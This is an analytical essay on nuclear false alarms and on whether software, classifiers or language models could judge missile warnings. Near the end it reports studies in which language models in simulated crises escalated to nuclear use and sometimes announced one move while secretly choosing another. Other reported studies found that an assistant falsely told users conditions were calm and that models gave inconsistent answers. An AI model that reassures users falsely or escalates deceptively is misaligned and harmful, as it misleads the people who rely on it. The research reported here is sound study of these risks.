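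The review's account of the scale and thresholds appears to depend on very few intelligence sources, and no public document establishes what the leadership would have done at a score of 39. The wider operation is better documented. East German intelligence files that survived German reunification refer to a Soviet catalogue of 292 indicators. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, also described the operation. He recalled that Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so his colleagues reported them without believing them.

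If Gordievsky was right, headquarters expected an attack and asked for signs of one, its officers supplied them, and the number of reports then seemed to justify the expectation. A program that added up the reports would have treated them as independent evidence, even though the same request from Moscow had prompted many of them.

Coincidence can mislead a scoring system in the same way. Borning recounts how, on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack.

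The reported jets were a flock of swans, and the fighters were escorting the Syrian president. The bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Officers saw a pattern in these four ordinary events because they were reading the reports during a crisis. A model that gave a weight to each kind of event would have produced a high score that night, without showing that each piece of evidence was weak.

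How much the RYaN score influenced Soviet leaders remains disputed. American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack, but the 1990 review criticised those estimates as too confident. The model could at most have supplied a prior estimate of the danger of war, which Petrov could not have used to determine whether the five missiles on his screen existed.

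### Perimeter and its crew

Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", was a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed or cut off the leadership. According to the usual accounts, it entered service in 1985. The preliminary command that Podvig describes gave a reserve command post similar authority, so this part of the danger he describes may not have fully existed on the night of Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

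Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, described three conditions for its use. The leadership or General Staff must have given permission in advance, during a crisis. The command post must have lost contact with them. Sensors must have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, from signs such as light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure. If all three held, the crew of a deep bunker could launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving forces.

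None of the false alarms described so far would have satisfied this rule, because none involved a nuclear explosion. Perimeter could wait for explosions because its designers built it to survive them. Yarynich argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to fire on a warning.

Borning describes a proposal by Blair with the same aim, under which the United States would withhold authority for any offensive nuclear operation for 24 hours after a Soviet attack. This would require communications that could survive for a day, but no program would have to judge a warning in minutes.

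All three conditions could be true without an American attack, because the sensors could establish that a bomb had exploded but not whose it was. If leaders had already given permission because of a crisis, an accident with a Soviet nuclear weapon near Moscow, or a terrorist bomb there, could meet the other two conditions by causing an explosion and cutting contact with the General Staff.

The evidence on whether a person could have prevented a launch comes from a few insiders, whose accounts differ. Yarynich said that a human crew made the final decision. David Hoffman, the journalist who interviewed Petrov, also described duty officers in an underground sphere and wrote that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. But some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s about a system that would launch automatically once its sensors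 were triggered. One of them, Viktor Surikov, who worked in the missile industry, said that designers had developed an automatic trigger but that the military leadership had turned it down.

Surikov's account would explain the disagreement, because witnesses who remembered the automatic design could have confused it with the system that entered service. It is therefore more likely that the system in service had a human crew. No published technical document confirms either version, and the system may have changed since the 1980s.

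Even with a crew, the human role in Perimeter could have been narrow. Three officers underground, out of contact with everyone above them, would have known almost nothing except what the system showed them. Petrov had colleagues to consult, but Perimeter's crew would have received the decision because nobody was answering.

Perimeter and Garwin's plan also shared a weakness because both would normally be switched off. Borning thought the United States would almost certainly activate any launch-on-warning policy only in a crisis. He pointed out that keeping the policy off until then amounts to admitting distrust of the warning system, but the country would then rely on that system when caution matters most.

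### Errors in the specification

A specification describes what a program should do in every situation that may arise. Borning considered it the hardest part of building such a system. Engineers can find a broken chip or a mistake in the code by comparing what the machine does with what the specification requires. If the specification leaves something out, that comparison will not reveal the omission.

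In the 1980s some computer scientists hoped that mathematical proof would make software reliable. A proof of correctness shows that a program matches its specification. Borning preferred to call this a proof of "relative consistency", because it only shows that two formal descriptions agree. Even if engineers had proved that the BMEWS program of 1960 matched its specification, it would still have raised the alarm at moonrise.

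Similar errors occurred in ordinary engineering. The Gemini V spacecraft landed about 100 miles from its target because a programmer had implicitly ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. In 1979 five nuclear reactors shut down after an error was found in a program that predicted how they would withstand earthquakes. The program added positive and negative numbers, so that some cancelled out, when it should have ignored the signs. Borning was unsure whether to blame the specification or the program, since there was probably no separate specification to check the program against.

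Safeguards do not remove the problem, because they need specifications too. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would start up out of step, and this delayed the first launch. One textbook that Borning cites estimated that 20 to 50 percent of program corrections introduce a new error.

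Long use under real conditions exposes many of these faults, sometimes within days, as at Thule. A launch rule can get that experience only in peacetime, because testing it in the conditions it is meant for would require creating a series of nuclear crises. Simulations help less than they seem to, because their designers test only the circumstances they have already thought of.

The German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann took up the same subject in a 1987 paper on computer-aided early-warning and decision systems, and have returned to it since 2020. Both worked on automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit rules. The expert systems of that time, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, could attach a degree of confidence to each conclusion, which made them better than a fixed threshold at handling doubtful data. But a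 program can only assign confidence to the explanations its rules contain. In the 1983 false alarm, rules that covered only "missile" and "equipment fault" would not have included the actual cause, sunlight on high cloud.

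## The 1995 rocket launch off Norway and attacks that begin small

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a single rocket over the Norwegian Sea, and the warning system apparently identified it as an American submarine missile. A missile-count rule would have dismissed the report at once, but Russian officers could not do so as easily because they knew a large attack could plausibly begin with one missile.

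### A research rocket and a missing letter

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya at about 9:24 Moscow time to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. Researchers often fired rockets from Andøya, but Podvig notes that this one was significantly larger than any before it.

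Norway had told Russia about the launch. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, dates the Norwegian foreign ministry's letter to 21 December 1994. The letter gave the launch site, the predicted impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The ministry could not give the hour, which depended on the weather. Some say the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on, while others say it got lost in the post. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received it.

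As with NORAD's test schedules, a program could have used the letter if somebody had entered its contents. A rocket that left the announced site and headed for the announced impact areas would very probably have been the one described in the letter.

### Mistaken for a Trident

The radar, near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula, could measure the position and speed of objects but not their size. Forden and colleagues worked out what it would have detected. The Black Brant had four stages, and the first two fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up behind the fourth, much as the discarded first stage of a Trident, the American submarine missile, trails the rest of it. The fourth stage had about the height and speed of a Trident's second stage while its motor is firing. The rocket then shed its nosecone at a height and speed that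 also fitted a Trident.

Wright (2015) writes in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that a computer compared the radar data with a stored database and identified the object as a Trident. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar's software would raise an alarm at these signs, but Russia has never released official details. If they are right, the software gave a reasonable answer to the narrow question of which known missile the object most resembled. It probably had no record of a Black Brant XII, because nobody had fired one from Andøya before.

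### Why one missile could matter

The rocket was flying away from Russia, which would normally be reassuring, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path could have carried several warheads to explode high above the Earth and blind the Russian radars. Such explosions ionise the air, which then absorbs and bends radar beams, and can also disrupt radio communications. Strategists call this a precursor attack because the main attack would follow while the defender could not track it.

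A missile-count rule handles a precursor badly. The count is one before the explosion, and afterwards the blinded radars would report few missiles or none, however many were on their way. A program would therefore need to treat a sudden loss of radar coverage as a danger sign in itself and stop using the radar's count from then on.

An attacker could also use a few missiles to kill the leadership. Forden and colleagues estimated that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them. Tridents from the Pacific could arrive without any warning, because Russia had neither radars nor satellites covering that approach. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains why such a strike might tempt an attacker. The Soviet system concentrated decisions so heavily at the top that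 losing the leaders and the central command post could have prevented retaliation. Reserve command posts and Perimeter existed to make retaliation possible even if the leaders were dead.

### What ended the alert

Once a ballistic missile's motor stops, gravity determines most of the remaining flight, so a computer that tracks the missile for a few minutes can predict where it will land. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Russian and Western accounts of the 1995 launch. In one, an officer told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, and that no extraordinary action was necessary.

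That prediction ruled out a strike on Russian soil. It was weaker evidence against a precursor, because a warhead meant to explode in space does not have to reach its predicted impact point. Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for roughly 10 minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. By then it had passed through much of the region where a blinding explosion would have been useful, and no explosion had occurred.

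The other reassurance came from satellites. In 1995 Russia still had enough of them to watch the American missile fields around the clock and detect a Minuteman launch within minutes. Forden and colleagues argue that a precursor with no attack behind it would have puzzled any Russian planner. Like Petrov, they compare the warning with what a sensible enemy would do. But in 1995 Russia could check for the rest of the attack with separate sensors, whereas Petrov had only the satellite that had raised the alarm.

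The satellite check was incomplete even in 1995, because the satellites could not watch the oceans where Trident submarines might be hiding. It soon became much less dependable, and by 2000 the satellites could work no more than 17 hours a day, according to a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that Forden and colleagues quote.

### How far the alert rose

Accounts of the Russian reaction differ so much that they can hardly describe the same morning. Russia Matters quotes these four:

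| Who | How far the alert rose |
|---|---|
| President Boris Yeltsin, the next day | He used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket with the defence minister and generals |
| Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, 1997 | It reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews at missile bases |
| David Hoffman, 1998 | It set off all three nuclear briefcases and raised readiness throughout the strategic forces |
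| Podvig, 2020 | It probably reached the early-warning army's command centre, and very probably not Yeltsin |

The briefcase, called Cheget, is a terminal for communicating with the military leadership and transmitting permission to use nuclear weapons. It does not launch missiles by itself.

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote that Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide and that "we believe" his senior officers told him he had to launch. That wording suggests an inference rather than testimony. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack. Yet he also writes that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming, which would make it hard to see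 why Russia was poised to launch.

Podvig first questions Yeltsin's own story. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. Podvig also cites a message from Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. Blair was a prominent critic of launch on warning, so he had no obvious reason to downplay the incident.

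Several Russians had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons while the war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's military reputation. *Izvestia*'s sources said that the missile-defence forces were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and welcomed a chance to look useful. The news agency Interfax reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later.

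Other Russians had an interest in playing the incident down. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* reports that the military insisted the alarm had stopped at the right time and the system had worked exactly as it should. Still, Podvig's version is the most convincing. The alarm probably reached a command centre in Moscow, but it remains doubtful that Yeltsin took part in real time. If he did, the most he could have done under the standard procedure was issue the preliminary command, and no account says he issued it.

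Podvig told Russia Matters that the Russian system "is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile launch". He thinks large alarms may go to the highest levels automatically. If so, the number of missiles reported would still affect who checks a warning first. Such a rule handles small false alarms sensibly, but a false report of 1,400 missiles, like NORAD's in November 1979, would skip the officers best placed to question it.

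### Must a nuclear attack be massive?

Chatham House notes that programmers could include the number of incoming missiles as a factor in warning algorithms. They could also allow for an enemy who attacks with only a few, but it is difficult to decide how likely such an attack is.

The Soviet warning system of 1983 was meant for a massive attack. Later Russian policy statements left more room for small ones. Ryabikhin writes that earlier doctrine included de-escalating a conflict through threats or strikes "of different scale", with conventional or nuclear weapons, and that the 2010 doctrine dropped this task. The option may still be in military plans, which no official nuclear-weapon state publishes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that the United States and Russia both keep the option of using nuclear weapons first in a crisis or a conventional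 war, and that each has hundreds of smaller weapons for the battlefield.

Since about 2020, American submarines have also carried some Tridents with a low-yield warhead. A limited American strike could therefore be a single Trident, which is what the Russian computers reported in 1995. Radar cannot measure a warhead's yield, so Russian officers would not know whether the missile carried one low-yield warhead or several large ones.

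Some missiles, such as Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Russia has fired many conventionally armed Iskanders at Ukraine. Counting such missiles gives little information about whether an attack is nuclear, because a large salvo may be conventional and a single missile may be nuclear. Ryabikhin argues that even a warhead landing on a country's territory would not justify a massive retaliatory strike, because it could be non-nuclear, or the result of a mistake or a terrorist act.

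The number of missiles to expect also depends on the enemy. Outside estimates usually put North Korea's arsenal at a few dozen nuclear warheads, so a rule that required hundreds of missiles would classify every nuclear attack North Korea could make as a false alarm. A program could store a different number for each country, since satellites can locate a launch on land, but the owner of a missile launched from the open ocean is harder to identify. Hayes considers the growing number of nuclear-armed states a problem for early warning and suggests that they share their warning procedures as a minimum first step.

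### What the Russian decrees require

Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence sets out when the country may use nuclear weapons, and Podvig quotes the conditions that concern warnings. The 2020 decree mentions "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking" Russia or its allies. The 2024 revision added "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which covers aircraft, cruise missiles and drones.

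The word "massive" applies only to the condition added in 2024. The condition for ballistic missiles gives no minimum beyond the plural. The difference may be because aircraft and drones cross borders fairly often, while ballistic missiles rarely fly towards Russia. Without the word "massive", the new condition could apply to minor incidents. A programmer who looked in these decrees for the expected number would find none for ballistic missiles, the weapons that matter most here.

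The decrees also set out what Russia reserves the right to do, which may differ from what it plans to do. Podvig points out that such a statement may be meant to make an attacker less certain. He thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed since Soviet times, when commanders waited for nuclear explosions before firing.

### Two single missiles, in 2022 and 2024

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It had no warhead and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about seven minutes after Pakistani air defences first detected it, according to Pakistan's military. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

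A missile-count rule would have correctly judged that this event was not an attack, even though the missile was real. But the count would have been the same if India had fired one missile at a Pakistani command post. Pakistan had no advance notice and very little time, and it could not have known during the flight that the missile was unarmed.

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired one Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Unlike the 1995 launch, this was a real attack, but the warheads were not nuclear. The Kremlin said it had notified Washington half an hour beforehand through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, set up under a 1987 agreement. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received short notice. According to Chatham House, no such channel linked Russia with Norway in 1995, and none had been created since.

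The description "one missile" fit a research rocket in 1995, an accident in 2022 and an attack in 2024. In 2024, advance notice of the launch was far more useful to Washington than the number of missiles. A program could use such notices, but the sender may also be the attacker. The program should therefore accept a notice only if the missile's path matches the announcement and the missile is not heading for the program's own country.

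### Attacking below the threshold

An enemy can adapt to a rule for identifying false alarms, unlike solar glare or a broken chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's software classes any warning of fewer than 20 missiles as a probable false alarm. An enemy might learn this threshold from a spy, or by watching which test launches cause bombers to start their engines. It could then fire 15 missiles at the radars, command posts and communication centres, and send the rest once those were destroyed. The software would class the first 15 as a probable false alarm, even if the rule had worked perfectly in peacetime.

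According to another Russia Matters article, some Russians already fear that in a crisis the United States might try to cripple Russia's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Washington might expect Russia not to respond with nuclear weapons, because that would bring American nuclear retaliation. The threshold here is the type of weapon, but the attacker's reasoning is the same.

A country could keep its threshold secret or change it at random. An attacker would then be more likely to misjudge it, but the country's own officers would find it harder to predict what their software would do.

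The better reply is that a country can dismiss a small warning and still retaliate if it proves true, as was already the case for the Soviet Union in 1983. Kimball argues that much of the American and Russian forces would survive even a massive attack and could still deliver a devastating blow. He put each side's deployed strategic warheads at some 1,400 in 2019. If the 15 missiles in the example carried eight warheads each, and each warhead destroyed one of the defender's, the defender would have about 1,280 left. The real losses could be higher, because one explosion at a submarine port or bomber base can destroy many warheads, but submarines at sea would escape.

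Firing early might also achieve less than it seems. According to the National Security Archive, Odom objected in 1979 that launch under attack would send American missiles at "empty Soviet silos". He added that the first missiles to explode could destroy American missiles arriving later, an effect called fratricide.

This reply works only if the country is prepared to wait. Carnegie Endowment (2015) saw no reason to believe that the United States and Russia had abandoned launch on warning as an option. Adding a missile-count rule to launch-on-warning procedures would make small false alarms less dangerous, but not large ones.

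Waiting also requires that someone with authority survives and can reach the submarines. A small attack on the leadership threatens both, so the argument for waiting is weakest against the attack an enemy would be most likely to hide below the threshold. Reserve command posts, a procedure for passing authority to a successor, and reversible precautions such as moving leaders to safety all help. A low missile count may justify not firing, but it is a poor reason to cancel those precautions.

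Kimball's argument applies to the two largest arsenals. A country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines hidden at sea might lose most of its force to 15 accurate missiles. If it dismissed a real warning of a small attack, it could lose all ability to retaliate, so it would have little reason to accept a rule that treats small attacks as unlikely.

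## Machine learning and language models as judges of warnings

Using machine learning for the judgement Petrov had to make would still require guessing how an enemy would attack. A learned program takes its thresholds from examples, and because there are no real examples of an attack, someone would have to invent them.

### How a classifier sets its own thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, such as "missile" and "not a missile". In a hand-written rule, a programmer chooses what to measure and sets the threshold between classes. For a learned classifier, engineers collect examples whose class they already know. A training program gives each measurement a weight, scores every example and compares the scores with the known answers. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times.

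Suppose, with invented numbers, that infrared software measures a source's brightness and how many kilometres it moves in ten seconds. A programmer might write: report a missile if brightness is at least 40 and movement is at least 4. Training might instead produce this score:

s = 0.04 × brightness + 1.0 × movement − 6

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 100 percent.

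| Detection | Brightness | Movement | Hand-written rule | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in clear air | 50 | 5 | Report | 73% |
| Missile seen through haze | 30 | 6 | Reject | 77% |
| Sunlit cloud | 90 | 1 | Reject | 20% |

The hand-written rule rejects the second missile because it is too dim, whereas the learned classifier lets fast movement make up for low brightness. An engineer can see why because the classifier has only two weights. A large neural network can have billions, and no single weight corresponds to a reason that an officer could check.

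### Many missiles, no attacks

Data on single objects are plentiful. Satellites have recorded missile tests, space launches and, in recent wars, hundreds of missiles in a day. Engineers can train a classifier on some of these recordings and test it on the rest. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021), who criticize automated warning, accept in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* that only machines can classify flying objects and work out their speed, height and direction fast enough.

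Such a classifier still needs a threshold above which it reports a missile. Bläsius discusses how to choose one in his 2026 book on AI and war, which Marischka (2026) reviewed in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*. The book uses two standard measures. Recall is the share of real missiles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its missile reports that are correct. The table applies them to an invented test with 100 missiles among 1,000 detections.

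| Confidence needed to report | Missiles found | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 | 90 | 99% | 52% |
| 60% | 95 | 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 80 | 1 | 80% | 99% |

Nobody can draw up this table for attack assessment. The only nuclear attacks, in 1945, came from aircraft, so no warning system has recorded a nuclear missile attack. Recall would be undefined because there have been no such attacks to detect. Precision would be zero at every threshold low enough to produce a report, because every report of an attack so far has been false.

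Training a program on such a record would reward it for always answering "no attack", even though it would then miss a real attack. That answer would have been right for all 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

Engineers would therefore have to simulate the attacks, and someone would have to decide what those attacks looked like. If they all resembled NORAD's test scenario of November 1979, with its 1,400 missiles, the model would probably learn to rely heavily on the number of missiles. It would then be applying a missile-count rule that nobody had written down, which is harder to find and question than a written one. Adding small attacks would help, but choosing their share of the examples would require another guess about what the enemy would do.

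Mixing simulations with recordings creates another problem. If every attack in the training data is simulated and every false alarm is real, the program can score perfectly by learning to tell simulations from recordings. Simulated signals are often cleaner than real ones, so the program might treat a clean signal as a sign of attack and dismiss a real attack because haze and radio noise made it resemble the recordings.

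Engineers could train the program without simulated attacks by using only data from ordinary days, so that it flagged anything unusual. This would refine the alarm levels in SAGE and BMEWS but share their limitation that harmless events, such as the first moonrise at Thule, can also be highly unusual.

Even good training examples go out of date. Bläsius and Siekmann expect more drones, satellites and colliding debris, which produce signals that are hard to interpret. They also expect steerable missiles that can evade detection, and they mention Kalaetron Attack, an electronic warfare system meant to stop enemy air defences from detecting aircraft. Such systems could leave officers without a second sensor to confirm a warning.

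An enemy with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of altered signals until the program misclassified one. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, adds that attackers could feed false data into the system or impersonate superiors in the conferences where officers assess an alarm.

The classifier's confidence would be just as hard to check. A confidence of 90 percent is accurate if about nine in ten of the warnings that receive it turn out to be real. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days of weather. To show with 95 percent statistical confidence that a program misses fewer than one attack in a hundred, engineers would need to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss, but they have only simulated ones.

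### Bläsius and Siekmann's objection

Since 2020 Bläsius and Siekmann have argued that no program can judge a warning reliably, because the data are uncertain, vague and incomplete. They explain these terms with everyday examples. "The owner of a car is its current user" is uncertain, because the owner's child may be driving. "A heavy car needs a lot of fuel" is vague, because "heavy" and "a lot" have no sharp limits. The brightness of an infrared signal is vague in the same way. "Birds can fly" is a reasonable assumption when information is incomplete, but it fails for an ostrich.

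AI researchers have methods for reasoning with all three kinds of knowledge. Some methods assign each statement a probability and combine the numbers, while others assume the typical case until something contradicts it. The conclusions can still be wrong, and the program cannot detect an error unless the error produces a contradiction. In the 1983 alarm, for example, the crew's checks found no fault, so nothing in the equipment contradicted the report of five missiles.

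They also argue that if a program ignores the world political situation, every false alarm is dangerous, even in peacetime, when people would doubt the alarm. If the program takes the situation into account, they say, it depends on information even vaguer than the sensor data.

Political context can also mislead people. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner. Bläsius and Siekmann think a machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal probably did not fit a cruise missile and a program could have checked flight plans in time. A specific fact that is hard to reconcile with an attack, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York in October 1960, is much more useful than a general expectation of war, which makes any alarm look more plausible.

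Their third point is that people cannot check the machine's answer in a few minutes. The answer may depend on hundreds of features, and the system usually cannot give a simple reason for it. bidt writes that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". This argument is convincing for a program that produces only a score, but less so for one that points to something an officer can look up. In November 1979, officers needed about a minute to notice that the sensor data did not match the attack on their screens.

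Bläsius and Siekmann write that neither people nor machines can judge a warning without error in so short a time, and they reject any plan to fire before the attacking missiles land, whoever makes the decision. In his book, Bläsius supports this with the general claim that an event is certain to happen eventually if its probability stays above zero forever.

That is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level and each year is independent of the others. At 1 percent a year, the chance of an accidental war is about 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century. But the claim as Marischka quotes it is too strong, because a risk that began at 1 percent and halved every year would always stay above zero, yet the total chance of war would never exceed 2 percent. Better software could matter a great deal if engineers and governments kept reducing the risk.

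### Would a machine have accepted the 1983 alarm?

Bläsius and Siekmann write that a machine would "possibly" have judged the 1983 attack warning to be real and started a response. Elsewhere they make the same claim without "possibly".

The claim is true in one sense, because Oko's software did accept the alarm. A newer program given the same satellite data and task might well have accepted it too.

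But Bläsius and Siekmann say Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought an American attack with only five missiles was unlikely. This is among the easiest parts of his reasoning to program. Software with a missile-count rule might have rejected the alarm at once, and so might a classifier trained on simulated attacks with hundreds of missiles. They list the plausibility of an attack pattern among the questions on which neither people nor machines are always better.

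They also stress Petrov's reluctance to cause millions of deaths, which a programmer could imitate by weighting the two errors differently. A machine's judgment of the alarm would therefore have depended on choices its designers made long before. Bläsius and Siekmann make this point too, noting that designers cannot foresee how their choice of features, priorities and training data will affect a particular alarm. This objection is stronger than their claim about 1983 and resembles Borning's objection about specifications.

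### Software that looks for innocent explanations

The case for using AI is strongest when its task is narrower than judging the whole attack. One example is Sankaran's proposed algorithm, which would collect the evidence that an alert is false. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided that people understand the risks better.

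Besides comparing sensors, such software could search for known causes of false alarms, such as the position of the moon, the angle of the sun, a scheduled test or an announced rocket launch. A conventional program can calculate the first two. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, might be better at finding a notice like Norway's letter of December 1994 and matching it to a radar track. An officer could read the letter much more easily than check hundreds of features.

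A search can also reassure people wrongly when it lacks data. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured this for weather warnings, where real cases exist. Fadurudeen replayed 117 cases based on official American alerts through an assistant built on the language model Claude. Without access to the alerts, the assistant told users that conditions were calm in 26 of the 69 cases with an active warning. Instructing it to disclose that it could not see the alerts did not help, as it then told users conditions were calm in 31 of the 69.

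These errors disappeared when the assistant had access to the alerts, but under a neutral prompt it raised some alarm in 87.5 percent of the cases with no alert. The developer's own, more detailed prompt reduced this to zero. Fadurudeen tested only one assistant, and even its best result, no false reassurance in 66 cases, is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5 percent. Still, he could measure both kinds of error and see which change to the system reduced them, which nobody can do with nuclear attacks.

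One way to limit the damage from an untested program is to let it lower confidence in a warning but never raise it. For example, it could change "high" to "medium" if it found an innocent explanation. Such a program could not create a false alarm, but it could cause a real attack to be missed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers miss 5 percent of real attacks without the program. The program explains away 60 percent of the false alarms that officers would have believed, but also 2 percent of the real attacks they would have recognised. Missed attacks then rise from 5 to 6.9 percent. A country that can retaliate after an attack might accept that increase in return for believing fewer false alarms. But nobody can measure the 2 percent, and an enemy could increase it by announcing a research rocket launch and firing a missile along the same path.

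Even if designers forbid the program to raise the confidence level, officers will notice when it finds no explanation for a warning and may conclude that a real attack is more likely. They would be right, because if finding an explanation lowers the odds of a real attack, finding none must raise them at least slightly. In the example, 40 percent of false alarms and 98 percent of real attacks remain unexplained, so an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5. If the odds were 1 to 100 before the search, they would be about 1 to 41 afterwards.

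SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that decision-support systems may push leaders to react faster and so increase the risk of error. A program that rules out known causes of false alarms in ten seconds would help only if officers used the time it saved for further checks.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In experiments published in 2026, language models had a different task, which was to choose or recommend what a state should do in a nuclear crisis. In war games in 2024, most of the models tested had tended to escalate.

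Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

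| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

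AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and demonstrations. The rates of actual nuclear use are lower, though still very high.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was the turn on which a losing side would be finally defeated. Unlike the minutes officers have to judge a warning, it did not limit the time for checking evidence. The percentages imply only six games without a deadline and eight with one, counting both sides when GPT-5.2 played itself. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

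Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of the long game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

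The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of these responses, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2 percent. The average rate for the two nuclear options was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

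Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about how readily models use nuclear weapons arises because they counted different things. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. Even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to use in about 28 percent of games of that length. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the models, and from opponents who kept escalating in games that one side had to win.

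The models often contradicted themselves, which is the most relevant result for judging warnings. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 percent of cases overall, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency came from a setting that deliberately adds randomness. Engineers could turn it down to make the answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

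Neither experiment tested whether a model can recognise a false alarm. Payne's simulated accidents come closest, because the opponent saw an escalation without knowing it was unintended. But the escalation had really happened in the game, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the missiles existed. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios had no correct answers, no human results for comparison and no option to ask for more information, as a sensible officer would do first.

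A useful test would give a model the sensor reports from recorded false alarms, mixed with simulated attacks, and score its judgements. The problem described above with simulated attacks would still apply. Testers would also have to disguise the famous cases, because a model trained on accounts of Petrov could give the right answer from memory.

### What governments have promised

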